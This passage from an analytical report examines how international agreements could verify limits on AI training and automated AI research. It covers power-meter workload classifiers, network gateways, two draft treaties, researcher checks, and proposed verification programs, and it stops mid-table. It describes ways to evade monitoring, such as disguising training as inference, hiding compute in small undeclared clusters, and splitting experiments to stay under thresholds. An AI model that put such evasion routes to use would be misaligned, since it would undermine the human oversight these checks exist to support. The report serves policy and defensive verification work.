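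The classifier was also tested on four ways of disguising training as inference, each time after being trained on the other three. It detected at least 99 percent of cases for three of the disguises and between 48 and 88 percent for the fourth. Adding a rule that checks for the power dip during weight updates raised the last figure to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

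This hardware prototype is promising, but it covers a single chip. Every sample of ordinary training contained at least one complete update, which is when training is easiest to recognize. A verifier in a real data center couldn't count on every five-second window containing one. The verifier would also need access to the building, and probably staff on site to make sure that nobody moves the probes.

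Even a perfect classifier would identify only the kind of work a chip was doing. Baker and colleagues consider this too coarse for most rules and treat workload classification as a supplement. Their sensor layer instead uses power readings for compute accounting, in which the verifier works out how long the declared jobs should take and how much power they should use. Undeclared work would make the declared jobs run more slowly than they should, push power use above what those jobs need, or produce a detailed power pattern that doesn't fit them. Nobody has yet shown how to predict a declared job's power use accurately enough, and Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

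If the gateway shows how much text a cluster sent to customers, the verifier could estimate the energy needed to generate it and compare the estimate with the meter reading. The comparison doesn't work for text that stays inside the cluster, such as synthetic training data or a research agent's notes.

Ansari warns that the patterns of training and inference could also become harder to tell apart as the two kinds of work grow more alike. Reinforcement learning already mixes them, since the model writes long answers and then updates its weights. An honest reinforcement learning experiment might therefore look much like disguised training.

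Measuring the energy used by a single request is further from practical use. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates energy monitoring of inference as speculative. Data centers have power meters and chips report their power draw, but the survey found no company that offers an energy figure per request.

### The agent's day from outside

Suppose the example cluster had a reliable power meter on every server and a gateway at its edge. The agent's model runs on the cluster's own chips, and the engineer who reads the results works in another building. The verifier would get the following record of the agent's day:

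| What happens | Power meters | Gateway |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads results, plans and writes code | Inference on four servers | Nothing |
| It downloads a dataset | Hardly anything | The file's size, time of arrival and hash |
| It runs twelve experiments for an hour each | Training on twelve servers for an hour | Nothing |
| It repeats three of them on four servers each | Training on twelve servers for three hours | Nothing |
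| It sends a two-page summary to the engineer | Hardly anything | A small outgoing message, with its time and hash |

From this record, the verifier could tell that somebody was trying many small ideas and then testing the best ones on a larger scale. It could also notice training on servers that the prover had declared idle. But like the chip's own logs, the record would not show the aim of the experiments.

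Compute accounting might miss the experiments, which took 48 of the cluster's 2,400 server-hours that day, or 2 percent. If the verifier can predict the power use of the declared jobs only to within 5 percent, a second agent could secretly do the same amount of work every day without exceeding that margin.

To learn the purpose, the verifier has to read the content. It can get the summary, which passed through the gateway, because the prover must be able to produce the text that matches the hash. It can't get the plan or the code this way, because they never left the building. Taps between the servers could capture the code as it moves from the agent's servers to those that run the experiments. Cankaya and colleagues announce further work on such internal taps, which would have to handle far more data than the gateway.

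A prover that rents its agent from another company would be easier to check in this respect, because every prompt and answer would cross the edge of the data center and the gateway would hash the agent's plans with the other traffic. The verifier could request all or a large share of the declared research servers' traffic instead of relying on a random sample to include the right message. A person or classifier inside the protected facility would still have to read the text and decide whether the research is allowed.

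## What draft treaties restrict and how they would check it

Power meters and hashed traffic might show that a cluster ran many small experiments, but that would be a violation only if an agreement forbade it. Two draft treaties from 2025 would forbid some AI research. Earlier surveys concentrated on chips and large training runs, as do most of the checks in these drafts.

### Ten methods for two violations

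*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect unauthorized training runs and data centers. It groups them by whose cooperation the verifier needs.

A state can use five of the ten verification methods without asking permission: satellite or aerial images, whistleblowers, measurements of energy use, customs records, and reports of large payments. Another three are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers, which work only if the suspected state admits inspectors. The last two, chip location tracking and automatic reports from the chip, need rules for chipmakers.

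The survey also describes ways to evade each method. A state could put a data center inside a power plant to disguise its electricity use, or pump its heat into a large body of water. It could buy chips through shell companies or make them domestically. Wasil and colleagues hope that several imperfect methods will cover each other's gaps, but they leave it to future work to test this against people trying to cheat.

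Most of the methods track buildings, chips, electricity or money. Even inspectors inside a data center probably couldn't detect a forbidden training run unless the chips kept activity logs. Inspections of developers come closest to checking research, because inspectors would interview staff, read training transcripts and perhaps review code. A company could avoid these inspections by moving the work to an organization that has not registered as an AI developer. Wasil and colleagues leave unauthorized inference to future work, including its use for AI research that could trigger uncontrolled AI development.

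In a survey first published in November 2024, Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Both draft treaties rely heavily on that idea.

### Limits on training and a register of chips

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, propose a halt that could last for decades. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and initially be the only members of its Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate checks on compliance. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the agreement.

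Article IV sets the limits on training:

| Size of the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with advance notice and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No notice or approval needed |

For runs in the monitored band, the developer would have to hand over its training code and an estimate of the computation, and give supervised access to all the data. The technical body could ask for checkpoints during training. The run could use only methods from an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist.

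These limits are low enough to prohibit DeepSeek-V3's training run, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Shavit's worked case is more than 100 times over the limit. By his formula, catching a run of 10^24 FLOP among 100,000 H100s would take about 7,600 chip inspections a year, compared with 60 in the worked case. Enforcing Article IV by occasional random inspections would therefore be laborious.

The draft would instead have states gather the chips in places where inspectors can watch them continuously. Article V applies to any connected group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Within 120 days, each state would have to move all such groups to declared sites and submit a register of their locations and serial numbers. It would have to update the register every 90 days, give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and destroy old ones only under supervision. Article VI extends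 the tracking to chip factories. Private owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work.

The limit of 16 is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues expect data centers with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A table in their appendix doesn't have clusters of 16 registered until the second year, which is inconsistent with the 120-day deadline in Article V.

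Article VII lists ways to check what the declared chips are doing: inspectors, cameras, power and network readings, functions built into the chips, declarations of the work, and re-running declared jobs. The technical body would choose among them. If no available method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. The agreement could therefore take effect before the technology is ready, but states might lose AI services they had expected to keep.

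### Why the draft also restricts research

A limit on computation becomes weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer have to report the run. A single invention can also cause a large drop. The transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

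Article VIII therefore restricts research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification. It names four kinds:

- Better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or greatly reduce the computation needed
- Methods for training outside monitored facilities or evading the limits in Article IV
- Advances in making AI chips
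- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The draft uses "restricted research" more broadly than this report does, because it includes research that would remain legal. The technical body would classify each restricted activity as prohibited or controlled. States would have to prevent prohibited activities and monitor controlled ones. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

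### Checks on researchers

Article IX explains how to check the research rules, and it is mainly about people. Each state would need an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighboring fields and punishes violations. For international checks, the draft suggests three methods:

- American and Chinese officials interview people who used to do restricted research or now work in related areas.
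- The coalition monitors the employment status of the same people.
- The United States and China place auditors in selected high-risk organizations, such as former AI companies.

An interview program could work if few people are able to do the research. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors in the published credits of six leading models, including 470 for GPT-5 and 199 for DeepSeek-V3. Allowing for companies that don't publish credits, they estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. An interview program could manage that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have some basic training in the field.

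The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, is a precedent for keeping track of experts through their jobs. It gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so they would have less reason to sell their knowledge. A research ban would similarly leave many AI researchers without their usual work.

Article X of the draft agreement adds protection and asylum for whistleblowers. Wasil and colleagues also suggest paying them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by giving whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their information leads to. The draft agreement doesn't set any payment, and its commentary warns that people might see one as a bribe to betray their country.

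States could also request challenge inspections of suspicious sites, up to 20 a year in each country. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and until then officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. That delay is reasonable for chips, which are hard to move unnoticed, but an operator could delete an agent's notes in seconds or send them out over a network.

A more serious problem is that a challenge inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries would continue to use their own intelligence services, but the other side might have to act on suspicion alone. Article XII allows a state with credible evidence of a violation to sabotage AI development or, as a last resort, destroy data centers by military force.

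### When an AI system does the research

Under Article VIII, a state must prevent prohibited research by any entity in its jurisdiction, so a company couldn't avoid the ban by giving the work to an AI agent. However, none of the checks in Article IX mentions AI systems.

The articles give very different results for the training job and the agent on the example cluster from the first section. The cluster has 800 H100s, so it would have to be a declared site. At peak speed, the training job on 256 chips would pass 10^22 FLOP after about 11 hours, so the company would need approval before starting. The job would have to stop after about 45 days, when it reached 10^24 FLOP. The agent's largest experiment takes about 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP, or 3.5% of the lower threshold, and would need no approval.

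The draft's definition of a training run includes large searches that try many settings. If inspectors counted all the agent's experiments as one search, the total would pass 10^22 FLOP on the eighth day. The draft does not specify when separate experiments count as one search, and a company would have good reason to describe each as a new project.

The company wouldn't need the declared cluster for the experiments. Article V covers only groups of more than 16 H100s, so it wouldn't apply to two servers with eight each. Those servers could finish the agent's 48 server-hours of experiments in a day, while the agent's own model ran at a declared site as ordinary inference. This fits Barnett's estimate, from the first section, that many innovations need few chips.

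The checks on people would also be less useful. An interviewer could question the engineer who receives the agent's two-page summary, but the engineer may know little about how the agent reached its results. An embedded auditor could learn more by reading the agent's plans and code, but the draft doesn't say which records auditors may see. Article VIII requires states to make controlled research available for review. That requirement could become the legal basis for demanding an agent's records, though it doesn't specify what they must contain.

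The whitelist offers some indirect evidence of prohibited research. If the agent discovers a better training method and the company uses it in a run above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors can see in the code that the method isn't on the list and ask where it came from. This would make prohibited discoveries harder to exploit within the agreement, but a state that planned to leave later could store them until then.

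Article VII could be read broadly enough to cover the agent's inference, because its aim is to prevent any prohibited use of chips. But the only example it names is large-scale training, and several of its tools depend on the difference between training and inference. Slow connections between servers, for example, would hinder large training runs but have little effect on an agent or experiments that fit in one server.

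Scher and colleagues acknowledge this gap, writing that it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new model than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous research. They considered the problem manageable because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much by themselves. Once a model can automate a substantial part of AI development, they argue, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive measures than those in the draft, which was meant to take effect before such models existed.

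Article XIII would let the technical body test models from declared runs, and the commentary suggests checking whether the training data prepare those models to automate AI research. These checks would not cover older models or improvements that don't change the weights. For example, a company could make its research agent more capable with better prompts and tools. The draft specifically excludes prompting from its definition of methods for creating frontier models.

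The coalition could extend the rules to agents fairly quickly. Article III lets the head of the technical body immediately change which research is restricted if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Finding ways to check compliance with the new rule would be harder, and Scher's 2026 catalog is about that problem.

### The draft published with a book

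*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has the same thresholds and limit of 16 H100s as the MIRI agreement, and much of the same wording. The two differ mainly in who makes the decisions and how much research they restrict.

| Question | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
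| Who governs? | The United States and China, by consensus | A new agency with a 15-member council, mostly by majority vote |
| Who approves runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP? | American and Chinese inspectors, in writing | The agency, with 30 days of silence counting as approval unless it asks for more time |
| Who learns about declared runs? | The technical body, the United States and China | Only the agency, unless it finds a violation |
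| Which training improvements are restricted? | Those with a large effect on general-purpose AI | Any that make frontier models more capable or AI development more efficient |
| What about approaches other than machine learning? | Restricted if they would advance toward superintelligence | All restricted |
| What would the verifier track about researchers? | Employment status | Employment status and whereabouts |

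The majority vote prevents a state from blocking an inspection of itself, but the United States and China would have to accept that other countries could outvote them. Following researchers' movements would also intrude on their lives much more than knowing where they work.

The MIRI agreement's narrower research rule is probably easier to accept than the rule in the book's draft, but harder to check. If a research agent tested a change that might make training 1 percent more efficient, the book's draft would restrict the test. Under the MIRI agreement, the restriction would depend on how large the effect could be, which is what the experiment is meant to find out. An inspector who saw only the plan would have to guess. However, the book's broader rule would cover an enormous amount of ordinary work, because engineers routinely make software more efficient.

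### What inspectors would learn besides compliance

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the national security magazine War on the Rocks, warns that better monitoring can make an agreement less likely. His example is a more modest deal than either draft, in which the United States and China only have to declare and monitor large training runs. He expects the following cycle:

1. A state fears that monitoring will reveal its secrets, so it limits access.
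2. With less access, the other side is less sure that the state is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement use the remaining doubt to demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks would reveal more secrets, and the state becomes even more reluctant.

Negotiations over a nuclear test ban ran into a similar difficulty in 1963. Earthquake sensors could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so a complete ban needed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven, though neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

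AI could speed up the cycle because software that finds violations can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data. Reports of when a company's chips were busy might reveal how often it runs experiments and, combined with satellite images and job advertisements, when its next model is due. A state also has to consider what a rival with better software could infer from stored data in ten years.

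Daley bases this on the history of arms control, and there is no AI agreement to test it against. He also assumes that both countries want a deal, but a country that expects a lasting advantage from winning the race has little reason to accept any monitoring. His argument still explains why improving the sensors may not be enough, and it applies to most of the devices in the previous sections.

His main remedy, which he calls filterability, is that the monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else. The inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. He also proposes that a panel trusted by both sides test claims about possible evasion, so that opponents can't block an agreement by raising every imaginable loophole. Joint experiments could begin before any treaty. Scientists spent two decades on such preparations for the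 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a pace he considers too slow for AI.

The MIRI agreement predates the article but addresses some of the problems raised in it. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of a training site, and the site logs their access to the data. Sensitive facilities, such as military ones, may rely more on automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors. Reports on researchers must protect private and secret information as far as possible.

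Article X weakens these protections by requiring the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, without filtering. Scher and colleagues believe that both countries will insist on judging the evidence themselves. They may be right, but sharing everything is close to the opposite of filterability. The draft from If Anyone Builds It protects secrets better here because the agency keeps information about lawful training runs to itself, but the two countries would then have to trust the agency's judgment.

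The MIRI team argues more broadly that avoiding a race to superintelligence justifies accepting leaks. This will persuade governments that see the danger the same way. A long halt might also make some secrets less valuable, since nobody could legally use a better method in a large training run. But information about a country's chips and military computing would stay sensitive, and training secrets would regain their value if the agreement collapsed.

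The conflict between verification and secrecy is greater for research than for training. To enforce a limit on training, a verifier might need only one number per run, and a well-designed system could hide the rest. To check research, a verifier has to read the plans, which may contain the ideas the company wants to keep secret. A protected facility could limit who sees those ideas but could not hide them from the verifier.

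NIPP, an American defense policy think tank, objects that AI is a general-purpose capability rather than a type of weapon, so the usual arms-control method of counting and capping weapons does not fit. In its view, countries compete over computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. Both drafts count some of these things, and chips can be counted. The objection is stronger against the drafts' articles on research, because nobody can count or cap ideas.

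### What governments have agreed

Governments have so far agreed to much less. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Its promises come from companies, and China would get no evidence about American research from it unless someone shared the auditors' findings.

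A few days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue between the two countries. The next exchange is due by November, according to Axios (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). As of early October, neither the accord nor the dialogue appears to have produced a published text on verification.

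The incident channel does resemble an early step in the MIRI agreement's plan for building up to a treaty. In the first stage, the two heads of state make a joint declaration and their governments begin research on verification. In the second, officials set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems once a year, and announce large training runs in advance. The governments negotiate research restrictions in the third stage, and the restrictions would take effect in the fourth.

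## Why logs of large training runs miss automated research

Much AI research has not needed large training runs, so tools for finding those runs would not help enforce the two draft treaties' restrictions on that research. AI companies now report that agents do a growing share of research.

### How much computing a new method takes

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the main phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. For each improvement, Barnett, who works at MIRI, added up the computation for all the experiments in the paper that introduced it and estimated the capacity of the hardware used.

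This is the source of the estimate in the first section that about half needed fewer than eight H100s. By total computation, 18 of the 36 used 10^21 FLOP or less. These five show the range:

| Improvement | Year | FLOP for the paper's experiments | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 0.1 |
| ZeRO, which spreads the memory for training over many chips | 2019 | Negligible | 50 |
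| FlashAttention, a faster way to do a central calculation in transformers | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, for choosing a model's size and amount of data | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | Not known |
| Multi-head latent attention, which saves memory when a model writes | 2024 | 1.56 × 10^23 | Not known |

An experiment can use little total computation and still need many chips. ZeRO gives mathematically the same result as ordinary training, so testing it required many chips but not training a whole model. Nine of the 36 improvements used negligible computation, mostly because they didn't change the result of training and so could be tested without a full run. A limit on FLOP would have stopped none of the nine, though a limit on hardware would have stopped some.

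Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers published, so the real totals, including failed attempts, were higher. But the researchers had little reason to economize and might have managed with less. He could not include methods that companies such as OpenAI and Google keep secret.

The finding that half the improvements used little compute also fits recent improvements less well than older ones. All eight entries from 2024 used more than 10^21 FLOP, and seven used more than 6 × 10^22. Excluding improvements that used negligible compute, the compute used grew about 2.5 times a year. If that continued, the median in 2028 would be around 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware would be about 1,000 H100s.

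DeepSeek-V3 illustrates why such research matters to a verifier. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares the 2.8 million chip-hours used to train it with the 30.8 million that Meta used, on better chips, for a similar model. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. The paper credits several techniques for the difference, including multi-head latent attention and mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token. By Barnett's count, the experiments behind each of these two techniques took more than 10^23 FLOP, which is a lot by the standards of his list but only 4 or 5 percent of the compute used in DeepSeek-V3's own training run.

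Barnett concludes that limits on computing alone would probably not slow research dramatically. Scher calls a cluster of eight H100s "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters, though he did not study the question in detail.

### Methods that need scale to show their value

Small experiments can mislead researchers. Scher cites practitioners who say that many ideas work well on a small scale and then fail on a larger one. Ideas can also do poorly on a small scale and well on a larger one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* when they compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced.

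They trained models with up to 29 million weights. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. They extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget, and estimated that early transformers would cut the computation needed at that scale by a factor of 352. Following the Chinchilla scaling laws, whose benefit also depends on scale, would cut it by another factor of 3.7.

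Together these two advances account for 88 percent of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale so that every doubling counts equally. They estimate that all the improvements since 2012 combine to less than a factor of 100 when training budgets are small. They conclude that limits on computing could slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use, because researchers might not recognize a good method without a large experiment. Larger experiments would also be easier for a verifier to find.

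The estimate of 352 is uncertain because it extends results from very small models to much larger ones, and LSTMs might do better if researchers spent more time tuning them. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer already reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 77 at the scale of 2017 models. It accounts for 72 percent of the reconstructed progress, yet its inventors used only 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. Barnett's list shows that the Chinchilla work took more than 2,000 times as much computation as the transformer experiments. A verifier that could see only large experiments might have noticed the work on Chinchilla, but not the invention of the transformer.

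A ban on large runs would also change what researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that recent methods may favor large training runs because developers have kept increasing their computing power. Researchers limited to small clusters would have more reason to look for methods that help small models, and Barnett considers this shift plausible.

### Looking for a small experiment with snapshots

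Shavit designed his memory snapshots for large runs, and his table of inspections stops at the size of GPT-3. The figures below, which are not his own, extend his formula to smaller amounts of compute using his assumptions: 100,000 H100s working at full speed, one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, and a 90 percent chance of detection.

| Computation | Chip-days | Expected snapshots | Chance of no snapshot | Inspections every 30 days |
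|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 11.6 | 1.16 | 31% | 628,000 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 116 | 11.6 | About 1 in 100,000 | 62,800 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 1,157 | 116 | Practically zero | 6,280 |

Eight H100s could do 10^21 operations in about 35 hours. They would log an average of 1.16 snapshots in that time, but because snapshots occur at random times, 31 percent of such experiments would log none (e^(−1.16) = 0.31).

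The formula then gives 628,000 inspections every 30 days for a company that owns only 100,000 chips. The number can exceed the chip count because the formula assumes that inspectors may draw the same chip repeatedly. In practice, inspectors could not reach the 90 percent goal, because even if they examined every chip every month, they would miss the 31 percent of experiments that left no snapshot. Reaching 90 percent would require the chips to log about twice as often and inspectors to examine all of them.

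At a more realistic 40 percent of peak speed, the experiment would take two and a half times as long, and only about 6 percent of such experiments would leave no snapshot. But the formula would still require about 251,000 inspections every 30 days, or two and a half per chip.

Many experiments are much smaller than 10^21 FLOP. In the example cluster from the first section, each of the agent's twelve one-hour experiments had about a 3 percent chance of appearing in a snapshot. All fifteen experiments together would leave 1.6 snapshots on average, from a total of 224 chips if each experiment ran on its own servers. Those snapshots would lead inspectors to the training transcripts, where they might notice an unusual training method but not the agent's reasons for trying it.

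### How much of the research agents do

The best-known figures on automated research come from AI companies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so outsiders can't easily check the number.

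The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern". The company uses this term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. This claim also rests on the company's own measurement. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention.

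Agents did less well in an independent test by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected the results in both case studies. Two cases are too few to establish whether agents can do this kind of research, and newer models have been released since.

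The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reviewed the evidence on automated AI research in an August 2026 report. In one Anthropic project on an open problem in AI safety, the company's models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers improved it by 23 percent in a similar amount of time. The research group METR used a simple forecasting model to estimate that AI would automate over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation as early as 2028.

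More automation doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. Ability on Anthropic's benchmarks seems to have risen faster starting with its Mythos models, but as of August 2026 the independent research group Epoch AI saw no recent speed-up in its own measurements. The Institute for Progress thinks full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress. A shortage of data could hold progress back, or models could improve at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, without getting much better at messier work.

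The need for new verification tools depends only partly on that dispute. Even if agents don't speed up progress, a rule against certain research has to cover the research they do. Scher points out that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware. But a government would face fewer legal and moral objections to watching an AI system closely than to watching a person.

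### A letter from the companies' own employees

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies were close to automating AI research and that AI's abilities might grow faster than people could understand or control them. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately ..." (quoted in The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*).

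*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved that day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. By August the list had more than 1,300 signatories.

The signatories agreed on less than the numbers suggest. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes some of the comments they left:

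- Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped that they would not become excessive.
- Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.
- John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the arrangements voluntarily before the government stepped in.

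The blogger thezvi explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* how people with such different views could sign. The signatories were asking for the ability to slow down later, so they could disagree about whether the time had come and how serious the danger was. Some critics suspected that they wanted to advertise their products or keep out competitors. O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he simply agreed with the statement and believed the signatories he knew were sincere.

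The voluntary arrangements Schulman prefers face an obstacle in US antitrust law. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that competitors who agree to slow AI development could be accused of restricting output or innovation. Existing exemptions offer only partial protection, so companies might need the government to take part or Congress to change the law.

### A program to build the tools

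The letter did not specify any technology. The Institute for Progress tried to fill that gap. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of the institute's report by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move people and computing power to safety research or to deploying existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues write that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks.

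The institute believes the threat of legal action might be enough to enforce such rules inside the United States. An agreement with China would need verification, and without better tools the two countries might have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centers. The institute warns that "pacing" could then amount to pausing.

It describes the technology as immature. By what it calls an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, and most promising methods have no working prototype. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a one-day event on the subject in May. Both numbers can be right, since attendees need not work in the field and the event also covered broader questions of checking AI systems. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), a Time magazine article,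 also describes the people building the technology as a small group of engineers.

To speed up the work, the institute proposes a public-private AI Verification Consortium. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, would lead it together with industry. The consortium would decide what an agreement needs to verify and by when, fund technical teams, and coordinate these projects:

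| Project | What it would provide |
|---|---|
| Hardware testbeds | AI servers that researchers may modify and break. One server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack over $3 million, and an ideal cluster tens of millions. |
| Small prizes | Money for solving well-defined problems, such as workload classification or faster cryptographic proofs |
| A "grand challenge" | A competition in which teams sign mock agreements and try to cheat or catch each other |
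| A pilot data center | A complete system running realistic work at an acceptable cost, with intelligence agencies looking for ways around it |

The grand challenge would address a weakness in much of the evidence so far. Rahman and Tajdari, for example, invented the disguises that their own classifier had to detect. In the competition, each team would have its own cluster of less than one megawatt and a budget for building verification devices. Teams could win prizes for breaking a mock agreement without getting caught, or for proving that another team had broken it.

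The institute also wants the military research agency DARPA to build complete prototypes and the National Science Foundation to fund the underlying science. It cites Project Vela as a precedent, in which DARPA developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 test ban treaty. Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared data centers.

For automated research, the choice of prize problems matters as much as the money. Both examples of small prizes concern what kind of computation a chip performed or whether the chip performed it correctly. Even with both problems solved, a verifier would not know what an experiment was for. The institute also lists AI inspectors that could read secret files and report only whether a company broke the agreement, but not among the first prize problems.

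There appears to be no public sign that the consortium, its testbeds or its prizes have started, but some related work has received money. In November 2026 a new research center, CCTI, announced a £2.4 million grant from the British agency ARIA for cryptographic proofs that would let AI agents check each other's claims without revealing confidential records. The methods might be useful for treaties, but the center has a different purpose. Its example is a manufacturer's agent choosing a supplier.

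### Counting research as a share of computing

Other researchers have proposed measuring a company's research as a whole instead of looking for individual runs. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much of their computing power goes to AI research and development, safety research, and serving customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. The auditors would add up all the experiments, so small ones would count too.

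In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose using these reports to limit the share of computing power that goes to making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid rise in ability driven by AI research) by a year. The estimate depends on how much research slows when it has less computing power, and Scher notes that earlier studies differ on this.

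Such a cap would limit the amount of research without ruling out any particular experiment. A company with 100,000 H100s could still use 15,000 of them for research, which at peak speed could run about 39,000 experiments of 10^21 FLOP every 30 days. The auditors would also have to distinguish research on abilities from research on safety, which can involve the same models and much of the same code.

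## Checking the work of research agents under an agreement

To tell research on AI abilities from research on safety, an auditor needs to know what each experiment was for. Scher's June 2026 catalog includes several ways to find out. It lists 28 mechanisms that could help verify a ban on certain AI research, but does not specify which research an agreement would forbid. Eight are for finding secret projects. Twelve apply to organizations that have declared themselves to the verifier because they could easily do forbidden research. Five check what declared chips are doing, and three are meant to keep capable AI systems and methods from spreading.

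Many of the mechanisms gather evidence from people. Inspectors could interview researchers, give them polygraph tests, or run sting operations to find those willing to join a secret project. A company could also submit a statement, signed by at least five employees from different divisions, that it is neither doing nor planning forbidden research. Scher expects a highly competent cheat to get around this. An honest employee could also be wrong about what an agent has tried.

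Five checks reach the agent's own work:

| Check | Material | Who analyses it | What the verifier learns | Existing counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference monitoring | Prompts, tool use and outputs | Classifiers, then people if necessary | Which sessions look forbidden | AI companies screen their own traffic for prohibited uses |
| Code review | Code, and possibly experiment logs and research documents | An AI system | A finding, such as "new training algorithm" | Automatic tools that look for bugs and security holes |
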